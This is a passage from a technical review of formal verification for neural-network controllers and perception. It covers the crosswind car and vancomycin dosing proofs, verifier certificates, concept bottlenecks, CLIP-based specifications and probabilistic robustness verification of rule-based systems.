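The bridge is a contract between the network and its environment, and the algorithm finds it automatically. It uses bound propagation to compute limits on the network's outputs over the whole set, then uses Z3 to check whether these limits guarantee that the next state stays inside the set. If Z3 can't prove this, the algorithm splits the set into smaller regions and tries each one.

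These are the times for the version of the task without randomness.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 48 | 410 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 56 | 1,204 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 seconds |

The method proved the invariant for every network size except 128 neurons per layer. For that network, it showed that the object could leave the set, so the attempted proof was wrong.

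A useful bridge has to relate the network's outputs to its inputs. Suppose a network controls a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then reset. It outputs 1 to reset it and −1 to increase it. The statement "the output is 1 or −1" is true, but it allows an output of −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4. The bridge has to include the condition that the output is 1 when the counter is at 3. For the same reason, the crosswind car's condition limits the network's output relative to the readings.

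A person still has to propose the invariant, and a test with only two coordinates is easy. Each cut divides a rectangle into four pieces, but the same strategy would produce 32 pieces with five coordinates.

Reachability tools don't need an invariant. They compute a region containing every state the system could reach after one step, then two, and so on. But their approximation errors build up, so they rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. On the largest network in the same task, one such tool, NNV, took a few seconds to analyse 50 steps. In some other cases, NNV and a second tool, JuliaReach, couldn't prove safety because their estimates were too loose.

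### A device that never gives an overdose

The crosswind car moves in discrete steps, but the same method can work when the world changes continuously. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network takes the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, far below the 68 million nodes the paper cites as Marabou's current limit.

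In their model, a dose D produces this concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The formula is not linear in time, so Marabou can't reason about it directly. But for a given patient, the height of the peak is just a constant m times the dose. If c is the current concentration, the network only has to satisfy

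c + m · dose ≤ the safe limit

which is linear. In the example code that *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* prints for this device, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the limit is 30. These values give m ≈ 0.0415, so at a concentration of 20 the largest safe dose is about 240.

The program proof, in Rocq, is again by induction. The device waits between doses for at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so the concentration from every earlier dose is already falling when it gives a new one. The new dose adds at most m · dose. The total can't exceed the limit before the next dose, when the same argument applies.

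Rocq also has to justify m, because it contains exponentials that Vehicle can't represent exactly. Vehicle uses decimal bounds instead, such as 0.4149 and 0.415, and Rocq proves that the true value lies between them. The proof runs to about 1,200 lines, which is a lot of work for a small network and a simplified model of the body.

The theorem doesn't show that the device would treat anyone successfully. A network that gave every patient almost no drug would also satisfy the condition. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated data from 50 patients and did not evaluate the quality of its doses. In the model, patients swallow the drug, although hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections by infusion.

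The formal statement also has a gap, because the total that the theorem limits includes only the doses the device gives. Drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the first dose but isn't counted in that total, so a patient who arrives with a high concentration could exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem. This looks repairable, since the earlier drug should also be declining, but a person has to notice the omission, because Rocq checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions.

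### What still has to be trusted

In both proofs, the interactive prover accepts the network's condition as an axiom because Vehicle reports that Marabou proved it. A bug in either tool could make the final theorem false, even though the prover checked every other step. Wrong answers in the 2026 verification competition showed that such bugs occur.

In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) sets a higher standard. Proof-carrying code, a term Necula coined in the 1990s, keeps a program and its proofs together so that they stay consistent. For a program that contains a network, she argues that the language should support all three lemmas and that a sound compiler should preserve them.

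Her example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. If the rear car can brake at rate B and the closing speed is v, it can avoid a collision as long as the gap is more than v²/(2B). At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be more than 40 metres. The condition requires the network to brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B). The car would therefore have to brake even when the one in front was a kilometre ahead, so a practical controller would need a less restrictive condition. The v² is also a problem because Marabou accepts only linear conditions.

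To avoid trusting the verifier, Komendantskaya proposes proof certificates. Verifying Marabou itself would be close to infeasible because it is a large and complicated program. But Marabou can write down evidence for each result, and a much simpler program can check it. Suppose Marabou reports that no x and y satisfy these three constraints:

x + y ≤ 3,  x ≥ 2,  y ≥ 2

The checker follows the certificate and adds the last two constraints, which gives x + y ≥ 4 and contradicts the first. By the Farkas lemma, every unsolvable system of linear constraints has such a certificate, though the constraints may have to be multiplied by constants before they are added. For a whole network, the certificate is a tree of cases with one such contradiction at the end of each branch.

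Isac and colleagues wrote the first checker for Marabou's certificates in C++, so users still had to trust that code and its rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. Vehicle doesn't use these certificates yet, so its results still enter the interactive prover as axioms.

A certificate also covers only the idealised network. The proofs assume real numbers, while actual networks store rounded numbers with between 4 and 32 bits. The order in which a chip adds these numbers can also change the result. Komendantskaya cites work showing that attackers can exploit numerical imprecision in the verifiers too. Cordeiro and colleagues want researchers either to verify the program that runs or to prove that guarantees about the idealised network carry over to it. Daggitt and colleagues say that how best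 to do this is an open problem.

The crosswind proof leaves no margin for rounding error, because its worst case adds up to exactly half the road's width. An engineer could use Marabou to prove a bound of 1.2 instead of 1.25, then show separately that rounding changes the network's output by less than 0.05. This is simple for a controller with two inputs, but bounding the rounding error gets harder as networks grow.

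File formats are another weak point. ONNX, the standard format for passing networks to verifiers, has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so two programs could read the same file as slightly different networks. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. A working group is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

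The compiler that closes the embedding gap must also be correct. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations for training and for Marabou are sound, but they didn't prove this for the export to interactive provers. If the export dropped the brackets in (x + 4)/8 and produced x + 4/8, the prover would produce a valid theorem that didn't apply to the car being verified. The developers consider such a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

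The dosing device shows how one tool's limitations can change the specification. Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so it can't search for a concentration "greater than the limit", which is what disproving "at most the limit" requires. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved "less than the limit" instead. But that condition fails for a patient who is already at the limit, even with no dose, so they split it in two. If the patient's existing concentration is up to 99% of the limit, the strict version has to hold. Above that, the dose has to be smaller than a tiny amount, which they count as zero. The theorem applies to the real device only if the device also rounds such doses down to zero.

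### Why measured inputs make this easier

The car and the dosing device both receive measured quantities with units. An engineer can write "within 3.25 metres of the centre line" or "a concentration of at most 30" as an inequality, derive the network's condition from physics or pharmacology, and ask a specialist to check that condition. The permitted range also fully describes the inputs the proof has to cover.

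Images offer neither advantage. The dashcam's network lemma would need a formula for images of a red light. Nobody has one, although some researchers substitute a second trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a specification should cover only images the camera could produce, and no precise definition of those exists either. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle isn't currently easy to apply to computer vision or language.

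Treating inputs as measurements can also hide a perception problem. The crosswind theorem assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If the position came from a camera and a second network, that assumption would be a claim about images, and the proof about the controller would not support it. For networks used as sensors, Daggitt and colleagues point to separate work on statistical guarantees. But a statistical guarantee allows some readings to exceed the 0.25-metre error limit, and the induction proof needs every reading to be within it.

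## The objection that an interface only moves the problem

A proof about the head of a concept bottleneck depends on the encoder in the same way, and this leads to an objection to interfaces in general. For the dashcam it goes like this:

1. An engineer can prove that the head brakes whenever it should, provided the concept values are correct.
2. That proof covers the car only if the encoder is correct on every image the camera could take.
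3. Proving that the encoder is correct requires a definition of "shows a red light" in terms of pixels.
4. Nobody has that definition, and the lack of it was the reason for adding an interface in the first place.

On this view, the engineer has proved the easy part and left the hard part where it was, inside a neural network.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if people could specify correctness for such networks, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

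The second premise is slightly stronger than necessary, because false alarms can't invalidate the braking proof, and a missed red light does no harm if the encoder also reports a car in front. But someone still has to rule out dangerous misses, which requires knowing which images show a red light.

Published systems tend to leave perception outside the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates a vehicle's perception from its controller and motion. A model checker, which searches through a system's possible states, analyses the controller and motion, while the camera and its network are represented in the proof only by an assumption. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) makes a similar separation for medical images. A model writes a report with findings and conclusions,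 and the solver Z3 checks whether the conclusions follow from the findings under a set of clinical rules. If the model reports fluid in a healthy lung, a diagnosis based on that fluid can pass the check. The paper accurately describes its guarantee as one of internal consistency.

### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a trained network stand in for the missing definition. Suppose f is the network that drives the car, and g is a separate network trained only to detect stop signs. The requirement to slow down at stop signs becomes

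{ x₁ = x₂ }  y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂)  { if y₂ = yes, then y₁ = decelerate }

The precondition gives both networks the same image. A verifier turns both networks into constraints and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything except "decelerate". If it proves that no such image exists, the property holds for every possible image.

However, in this theorem a stop sign is whatever g classifies as one. If g misses signs covered in snow, f can drive past them and the theorem is still true. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, f has to slow down for the balloon. A g that always outputs "no" would make the property true of every f.

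Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could publish reference networks. Many people could then test the same g and report its errors, but the regulator would still have no definition of a stop sign against which to prove g correct.

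They tried the method on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign, using a version of Marabou they had extended to handle several networks. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the standard language for giving properties to verifiers still couldn't express a property of several networks. One property was that whenever g detects a given class, f outputs that class. They proved this for all their traffic-sign networks. For digits, one check timed out and the others all found counterexamples.

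The networks were tiny. The traffic-sign images were 16 by 16 pixels, and g had three hidden layers of five units each. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains why the proofs succeeded. They don't report how often g recognised real signs. This makes the proofs hard to interpret, because a network that rarely outputs "yes" can easily satisfy the property.

They also used an autoencoder as a specification network to exclude meaningless images. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually badly if the image is unlike its training data. Requiring a small rebuilding error led the verifier to counterexamples that looked like digits. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. An imperfect autoencoder can still help with debugging, because a person can look at a counterexample and judge whether it matters.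 A successful proof produces no image to check, so errors in the specification network are much harder to notice.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) had already defined a property of the input with a trained classifier, which reads the property from one of the network's inner layers. The paper's check is equivalent to the intended one only under an assumption it states.

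### Reading concepts through CLIP

Training a separate network for each concept takes labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces a vector of 512 numbers, and CLIP was trained on captioned images so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To measure how strongly an image shows "metallic", Mangal and colleagues compare the direction of the image's vector with the average direction of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

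Their specifications compare the strength of two concepts, for example:

if the model predicts "truck", then *wheels* > *ears*

They checked ResNet18, an image classifier whose last layer receives 512 inner values. Including CLIP's large image encoder would have made the proof very hard to scale, so they fitted a map r(z) = Mz + d from ResNet18's inner values z to CLIP's. The proof then involves only this map, the caption directions and ResNet18's last layer. These all lead to linear constraints, so each check took seconds.

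The test used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, labeled for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it. Pairing relevant attributes with irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, including 72 for trucks. Except for those involving text, the truck comparisons consistently held on a high share of test images. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's values on test images (R² = 0.786).

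The mismatch can change what the model appears to detect. CLIP correctly classified one photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When the researchers passed ResNet18's inner values through the map, CLIP's classifier also chose "ship". This is arguably what an engineer debugging ResNet18 wants, since the map reproduced its mistake. But it means that "*wheels* > *ears*" describes ResNet18's inner values, translated into CLIP's, and may be false of the photograph. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to this way of measuring concepts.

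The proofs also covered little. Each applies to a region, defined by lower and upper limits on every inner value, and the properties held only in small regions. The researchers used patterns in the network's activity to divide the truck and car images into 21 such regions. Every specification held in three of them, but each of those three contained only one valid input.

A later proposal, *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), uses CLIP to check whether a rover has reached a traffic cone. The cone counts as reached when the similarity between the image and a caption exceeds 0.4. This is precise enough for a formal specification, but someone still has to test how well that threshold corresponds to reaching a cone.

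Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP can be imprecise about terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". That would be a serious problem for road signs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, similarly warn that concept bottlenecks may inherit a pretrained model's mistakes about what the concept names mean if they take their concepts from that model instead of human labels, though they need less labelling.

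### Staying close to labelled images

An engineer can also do without a second model and settle for a robustness property. If a person has labelled a photograph x* as showing a red light, the verifier tries to prove that

if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then *red*(x) = 1

where d measures how much two images differ and ε is small enough that the change couldn't remove the light. The definition now comes from a person, and it's hard to argue with, but like Păsăreanu and colleagues' regions it covers only inputs close to a known example. Driving forward a few metres can change many pixels by far more than ε, so the next image may need its own label and its own proof.

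Dankworth and Schwalbe add concepts to this local approach. They propose attaching simple linear classifiers to a trained network's hidden layers, to read out concepts such as "red" and "octagonal". They would then search near a labelled image for a small change that breaks a rule such as

red and octagonal → stop sign

To break the rule, an attack must keep both concepts on while making the network stop reporting a stop sign. An ordinary attack only has to remove the stop sign from the output. The researchers prove that the set of outputs that break the rule is never larger than the set that counts as success for an ordinary attack. They hope that attacking the rule will produce more informative examples for retraining, but their short position paper leaves the experiments for future work.

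The smaller set of violations is also a safety weakness. If a small change makes the network miss both the octagon and the stop sign, the rule still holds because its condition is false, and the car can drive through the junction. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect attacks on concepts to be easier than attacks on the logic, because concept readouts are noisy. If they are right, the most likely failures are ones this rule can't detect. A search that finds no attack also doesn't prove that none exists.

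According to Marra and colleagues, a guarantee covers the user's actual requirement only if the formal specification captures that requirement and the model's computations respect the meanings of the symbols. Suppose a network receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events and has to output the probability that both occur, which is 0.14. A constraint layer could keep the output between 0 and 1, but 0.6 would also satisfy that constraint. Correct final answers don't show that the computations respect the symbols' meanings either, because a network can reach those answers through a reasoning shortcut.

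### Testing what nobody can define

The best reply to the objection is that the encoder can be tested, even though nobody can prove it correct on all real images. A test requires people who can look at an image and agree on whether it shows a red light, but it doesn't require a definition of a red light in terms of pixels. The third premise is therefore true of proofs but not of measurements. Engineers already rely on measurements for ordinary sensors such as thermometers, which they use without proving them correct from first principles.

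The interface also makes testing easier. Some combinations of concepts, such as a red light together with a pedestrian and an ambulance, may never appear in the test data. The proof about the head covers them anyway, so the tests can focus on whether each concept value is right. Combinations can still affect those values, since a lorry can hide a traffic light and make *red* harder to predict, but testers can look for such cases deliberately. Zheng and colleagues recommend generating tests by varying objects and their relations instead of pixels, and measuring how many of the relevant situations the tests have covered.

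Engineers can also reuse the results. If they change the braking rule, they have to redo the proof about the head, but the tests of the red-light detector remain valid as long as the driving conditions are the same. They could also use the same detector for a second rule about when to set off.

When something goes wrong, the interface helps show which part failed. Suppose an engineer has proved that the head brakes whenever *red* = 1, and the car runs a red light anyway. If the proof was sound and the brakes worked, *red* must have been 0, and an investigator can check the recorded value. An ordinary end-to-end network has no such value to record. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) tries to make the same diagnosis for ordinary networks by comparing their inner values with those of a vision-language model. If the two lead to different classifications,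 the method attributes the mistake to the encoder. The paper calls this only a likely explanation, and the diagnosis depends on the vision-language model being right about the image.

Zheng and colleagues base their agenda on this division of labour. They want formal proofs for the parts whose correctness someone can specify, and tests and run-time checks for the rest. They describe symbolic world models as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth".

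This is a good answer to the claim that an interface gains nothing. But an engineer who accepts it gets only a probability that the car brakes at red lights instead of a proof.

### An error budget

The union bound gives a simple limit on that probability. If pⱼ is the probability that concept j is wrong on an image, then

P(at least one of the k concepts is wrong) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The sum of the concepts' error rates is an upper limit on how often at least one concept is wrong. It can be too high because it counts an image with several errors several times. With ten concepts, each wrong on 0.1% of images, at most 1% of images have any error. If the head is provably right whenever all ten concepts are right, the car makes a wrong decision on at most 1% of images. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about 0.996% of images have at least one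 error, and if all ten concepts fail on the same images, 0.1% do.

An error bound of one percent is still high for a car. At 30 images a second, it allows a misread image about every three seconds on average, although one misread image may not matter if the next few are read correctly. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require each concept to be wrong at most once in ten million images. Showing this for a single concept with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent test images without an error.

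An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If pedestrians appear in one image in 1,000, an encoder that always reports "no pedestrian" is wrong on only 0.1% of images and stays within the error budget. The contract therefore needs a separate limit on how often the encoder misses pedestrians in images that contain them.

The bound holds only for the distribution of images that the engineers tested. Suppose each concept is wrong on 0.1% of the test images, and all the errors occur in the 10% of images that show night scenes. Each concept is then wrong on 1% of the night images. For a car that drives only at night, the bound rises from 1% to 10%, even though the encoder, the head and the proof are unchanged. Engineers would have to test night images separately and give them their own error budget.

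## How much can be proved about the network that predicts the concepts

Tests can estimate how often a concept encoder makes mistakes, but only under conditions like those the testers sampled. A robustness proof is narrower but covers infinitely many images. For the dashcam, a verifier might prove that the score for *red* stays above 0.9 for every image close to a particular photograph of a red light.

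*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of proof from the networks to the logical rules that use their outputs. It addresses systems in which networks output a probability for each concept and the rules combine these probabilities into an answer.

### Turning the rules into arithmetic

Their main example has two networks that receive the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs probabilities for *red* and *car*. An action selector outputs probabilities for *brake* and *accelerate*, which always add up to 1. There are two rules:

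- If there is a red light or a car in front, the car brakes.
- The car accelerates exactly when it doesn't brake.

The system computes the probability p that both rules hold. It could do this by listing all 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no values and adding up the probabilities of the five that obey the rules. The car brakes in four of these, which cover every combination of red light or no red light and car in front or no car in front. In the fifth, it accelerates with no red light and no car in front. This sum is called a weighted model count, and with n values it can involve up to 2ⁿ combinations.

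Knowledge compilation avoids the list by turning the rules in advance into an arithmetic circuit, much like the circuits in semantic probabilistic layers. For the braking rules the circuit computes

p = *brake* + *accelerate* · (1 − *red*) · (1 − *car*)

If *red* is 0.6, *car* is 0.8, *brake* is 0.7 and *accelerate* is 0.3, then p = 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724.

The circuit is ordinary arithmetic, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the networks' outputs and export the whole system as one ONNX file. A verifier can then treat the rules as a few extra layers and propagate bounds from the pixels to p. An image passes if p stays above 0.5 under every change that alters each pixel value by at most a chosen amount ε.

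The proof also relies on the circuit matching the rules. *XLOG* (2026) describes an engine that runs such circuits on graphics processors and checks each finished circuit against the logical formula it came from. The check doesn't cover the earlier steps that produce the formula, so it would miss a mistake in them.

### Intervals through the braking rule

Suppose bound propagation has produced these limits on the networks' outputs for all images within ε of a photograph (the numbers are invented):

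| Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *red* | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| *car* | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| *brake* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *accelerate* | 0.2 | 0.4 |

p is lowest when *brake* and *accelerate* are lowest and *red* and *car* are highest, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.606. The opposite choices give 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.86. Since 0.606 is above 0.5, the image passes. The four intervals act as a contract, because the networks' outputs are guaranteed to stay within them and the circuit's bounds hold for any values within them.

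These bounds are slightly too wide because the separate intervals don't reflect that the two probabilities add up to 1. When *brake* is 0.6, *accelerate* must be 0.4, so the true minimum is 0.612. By the same reasoning, the true maximum is 0.83.

The loss of precision can be worse when a circuit uses the same probability twice. One example is the rule that exactly one of two traffic lights is red. If a and b are the probabilities that each light is red, the circuit computes a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). When a is between 0.1 and 0.3 and b is between 0.6 and 0.9, interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately and puts the total between 0.43 and 0.93. The true range is 0.54 to 0.82, so interval arithmetic fails to prove that the total stays above 0.5.

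An exact method can find the output's true range by checking only the combinations of interval endpoints. If every probability except one stays fixed, the output changes along a straight line as that one varies, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of that probability's interval. Two probabilities give four combinations to check, but 20 give more than a million.

### Why exact bounds are so hard

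Manginas and colleagues show that finding exact bounds is NP^#P-hard for a system that starts from the rules without compiling them first. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a formula. NP^#P contains search problems in which checking one candidate can require solving such counting problems.

Two special cases show why the problem is difficult. If every concept has probability 0.5, all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely, so computing p means counting the combinations the rules permit and dividing by 2ⁿ. If every probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the highest possible p is 1 when the rules permit some combination and 0 when they permit none, so finding it solves satisfiability problems like 3-SAT.

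If some of the probabilities are fixed at 0.5 and the others can range from 0 to 1, a verifier looking for the highest p has to search for the values of the second group that permit the most combinations of the first. It has to count those combinations for each candidate it evaluates. The conference version of the work, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), states that a yes-or-no form of the core problem is NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of the combinations satisfy a formula. A complete problem belongs to its class and is among the hardest in it.

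Compilation does the counting once, in advance. Each candidate then takes only one pass through the circuit. The search over interval ends remains, however, and Manginas and colleagues describe it as NP-hard for every image. Compilation can also take exponential time in the worst case. *DPNL* (2026) describes an alternative that explores combinations directly and can stop early with certified limits on p. For example, if the permitted combinations explored so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the forbidden ones 0.3, p must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Those limits apply to one set of concept probabilities, so on their own they don't cover changes to the image.

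### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues first tested how well their method scales to larger circuits. The system reads several handwritten digits and computes a probability for each possible sum. Adding digits enlarges the circuit, because there are more ways to reach each total, but the network stays the same. The network is a small convolutional one that reads 98% of single digits correctly.

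The approximate method uses interval arithmetic throughout. The hybrid method uses interval arithmetic for the network, then an optimisation solver to find exact limits for the circuit. The table gives results for ε = 0.001. The bounds on the probability of the correct sum are averages over the test set.

| Digits | Approximate bounds | Hybrid bounds | Verified, approximate | Verified, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
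| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The approximation makes little difference at these sizes, though the gap reaches 1.6 percentage points with five digits. The hybrid method is far slower. With ε = 0.01 and five or six digits, it verified nothing in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the approximate method ran on one. With ε = 0.001 and six digits, it processed fewer than 5% of the examples.

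Most of the difficulty seems to come from the network. A network with 98% accuracy on each digit classifies all five correctly about 90% of the time if its errors are independent. The approximate method verified about 77% of the five-digit sums, and exact bounds on the circuit closed less than two points of that roughly 13-point gap. The rest must come from loose intervals at the network's output or from sums that really do change when the inputs change slightly.

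Exact verification of the network was also slow. Marabou didn't support some of the operations in the full system, so the researchers ran it only on the single-digit network, where it took an average of 314 seconds per image. The approximate method was several orders of magnitude faster, even on the whole system. But Marabou is only one exact tool, and the researchers didn't try one that combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, as the winner of the 2026 verification competition does.

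### Driving images and the size of a brightness step

For the braking rules, Manginas and colleagues used frames from ROAD-R, the driving dataset with logical requirements. They kept 3,143 frames that obeyed the rules, meaning that the car was either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or had stopped with a red light or a stopped car ahead. A frame in which the car had stopped only for a pedestrian would therefore not qualify.

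The detector and the action selector each had six layers, and they were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on test images. Each image contained 230,400 input values. The last column of the table compares ε with the smallest brightness change that an ordinary image file can record.

| ε | Verified images | Share of one brightness step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.3% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 2.6% |
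| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 26% |

Each check took about 0.09 seconds, whatever the value of ε.

The comparison with brightness assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is common, but Manginas and colleagues don't state their scale. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so one step on this scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The largest ε, at which no image passed, is about a quarter of a step. If the values ran from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 255, each ε would be an even smaller fraction of a step.

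This makes the guarantee very weak. If every input value is a stored brightness level, the only image within 0.001 of a photograph is the photograph itself, so running the system on it once would establish just as much. Resizing an image averages neighbouring pixels, which can produce values between those levels, so the proofs may cover a few distinct inputs. They don't cover the much larger changes caused by rain, glare or a slight movement of the camera.

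Interval arithmetic may have produced bounds too loose to prove anything, so the zero in the last row doesn't show that such tiny changes break the rules. Using exact bounds for the circuit made almost no difference on these images, because the circuit is small and nearly all the looseness comes from the networks.

As with a constraint layer, a missed red light can go unnoticed. Suppose both networks miss one, so that *red*, *car* and *brake* are all 0.05 and *accelerate* is 0.95. Then p = 0.05 + 0.95³, or about 0.91, and the system reports that the rules probably hold even though the car drives through the light. If p stays above 0.5 under small changes to the image, the image counts as verified. A system that always braked would pass too, since p is never lower than *brake*.

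The rules in this example don't control the car either. The action selector receives the image directly, so *red* and *car* are auxiliary outputs, and p measures how well the two networks agree. The same method would work for a concept bottleneck, with the head replacing the circuit. But without a pixel-level definition of a red light, the proof would still only show that the system's output is stable near chosen images.

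### Extending the proofs to larger changes

Interval arithmetic is among the loosest forms of bound propagation, so tighter bounds are possible. Manginas and colleagues suggest methods that track how values depend on each other. They also expect certified training to substantially increase the size of the changes they can verify.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each image. Certified training also computes bounds for all images within ε of it and penalises the worst error those bounds allow, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. This often lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so a braking system would need to gain enough provable stability to justify the extra mistakes. No result from 2026 seems to show how much certified training helps when networks feed their outputs into a rule circuit.

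*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, 2025) tightens the bounds for ordinary networks by combining bound propagation with random sampling to estimate the range of values inside a network. Its largest certified ε was up to 3.31 times that of related methods. In the driving example, 82.64% of images passed at an ε of 0.0001. A gain of that size would raise this ε to 0.00033, which is still less than a tenth of a brightness step on the 0–1 scale. The result is also not a full proof, because sampling can miss extreme values, so it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

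### How stable concept predictions are

A successful attack complements these proofs by finding a nearby image on which the prediction changes. The share of images that a verifier proves stable is a lower bound on the share that are actually stable, and the share whose predictions no attack has changed is an upper bound.

In early work, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, looked for barely visible changes to images that altered the concepts a model predicted but not its final answer. They used the bird and knee X-ray tasks from Koh and colleagues, plus handwritten digits labelled with 12 concepts. They started from images for which the model gave the right answer and predicted the concepts reasonably accurately. The table shows how many of the targeted concepts they could remove or, for X-rays, shift by a large amount.

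| Training | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Adversarial training trains the model to predict the right concepts even on images altered to mislead it. The hybrid version trains the encoder first and then both parts together. This made the attacks succeed considerably less often, but the researchers measured it with their own attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. The 1% figure for X-rays therefore doesn't prove that the other 99% of concept values are stable.

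Sequential training was generally more stable than joint training in these tests, and it also suits contracts better. But an attack meant to disrupt all the X-ray concepts together moved the sequential model's values by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57.

Instability of this kind is easy to miss because the final answer stays the same. If the network stops detecting a red light in the dashcam image but still detects a car in front, the vehicle brakes as it should. But a second rule that uses *red* to decide when to start moving could then fail, even if an engineer has proved it correct for accurate concept values.

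Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that concept bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, kept more of their final answers correct than end-to-end models under weak and moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that studies conflict on whether bottlenecks improve robustness mainly because they measured different things. An attack can change the concepts a model predicts without changing its final answer.

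Zhang and colleagues separated these effects using an image generator with its own concept layer. Geometric perturbations add noise to the generator's internal code, which changes the image gradually. Semantic perturbations switch chosen concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, before the image is generated. The researchers compared a standard image classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network, using images for which both models initially gave the same prediction.

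On birds, the bottleneck's prediction changed more often than the standard classifier's at every level of both kinds of perturbation, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts had changed. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Semantic perturbations are also hard to interpret as a test of robustness, since changing a bird's wing colour may make a different species the right answer.

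Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates by randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each version and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer, p_B that of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer then can't change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

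where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.38. In practice the probabilities are estimates, here from 1,000 noisy samples, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

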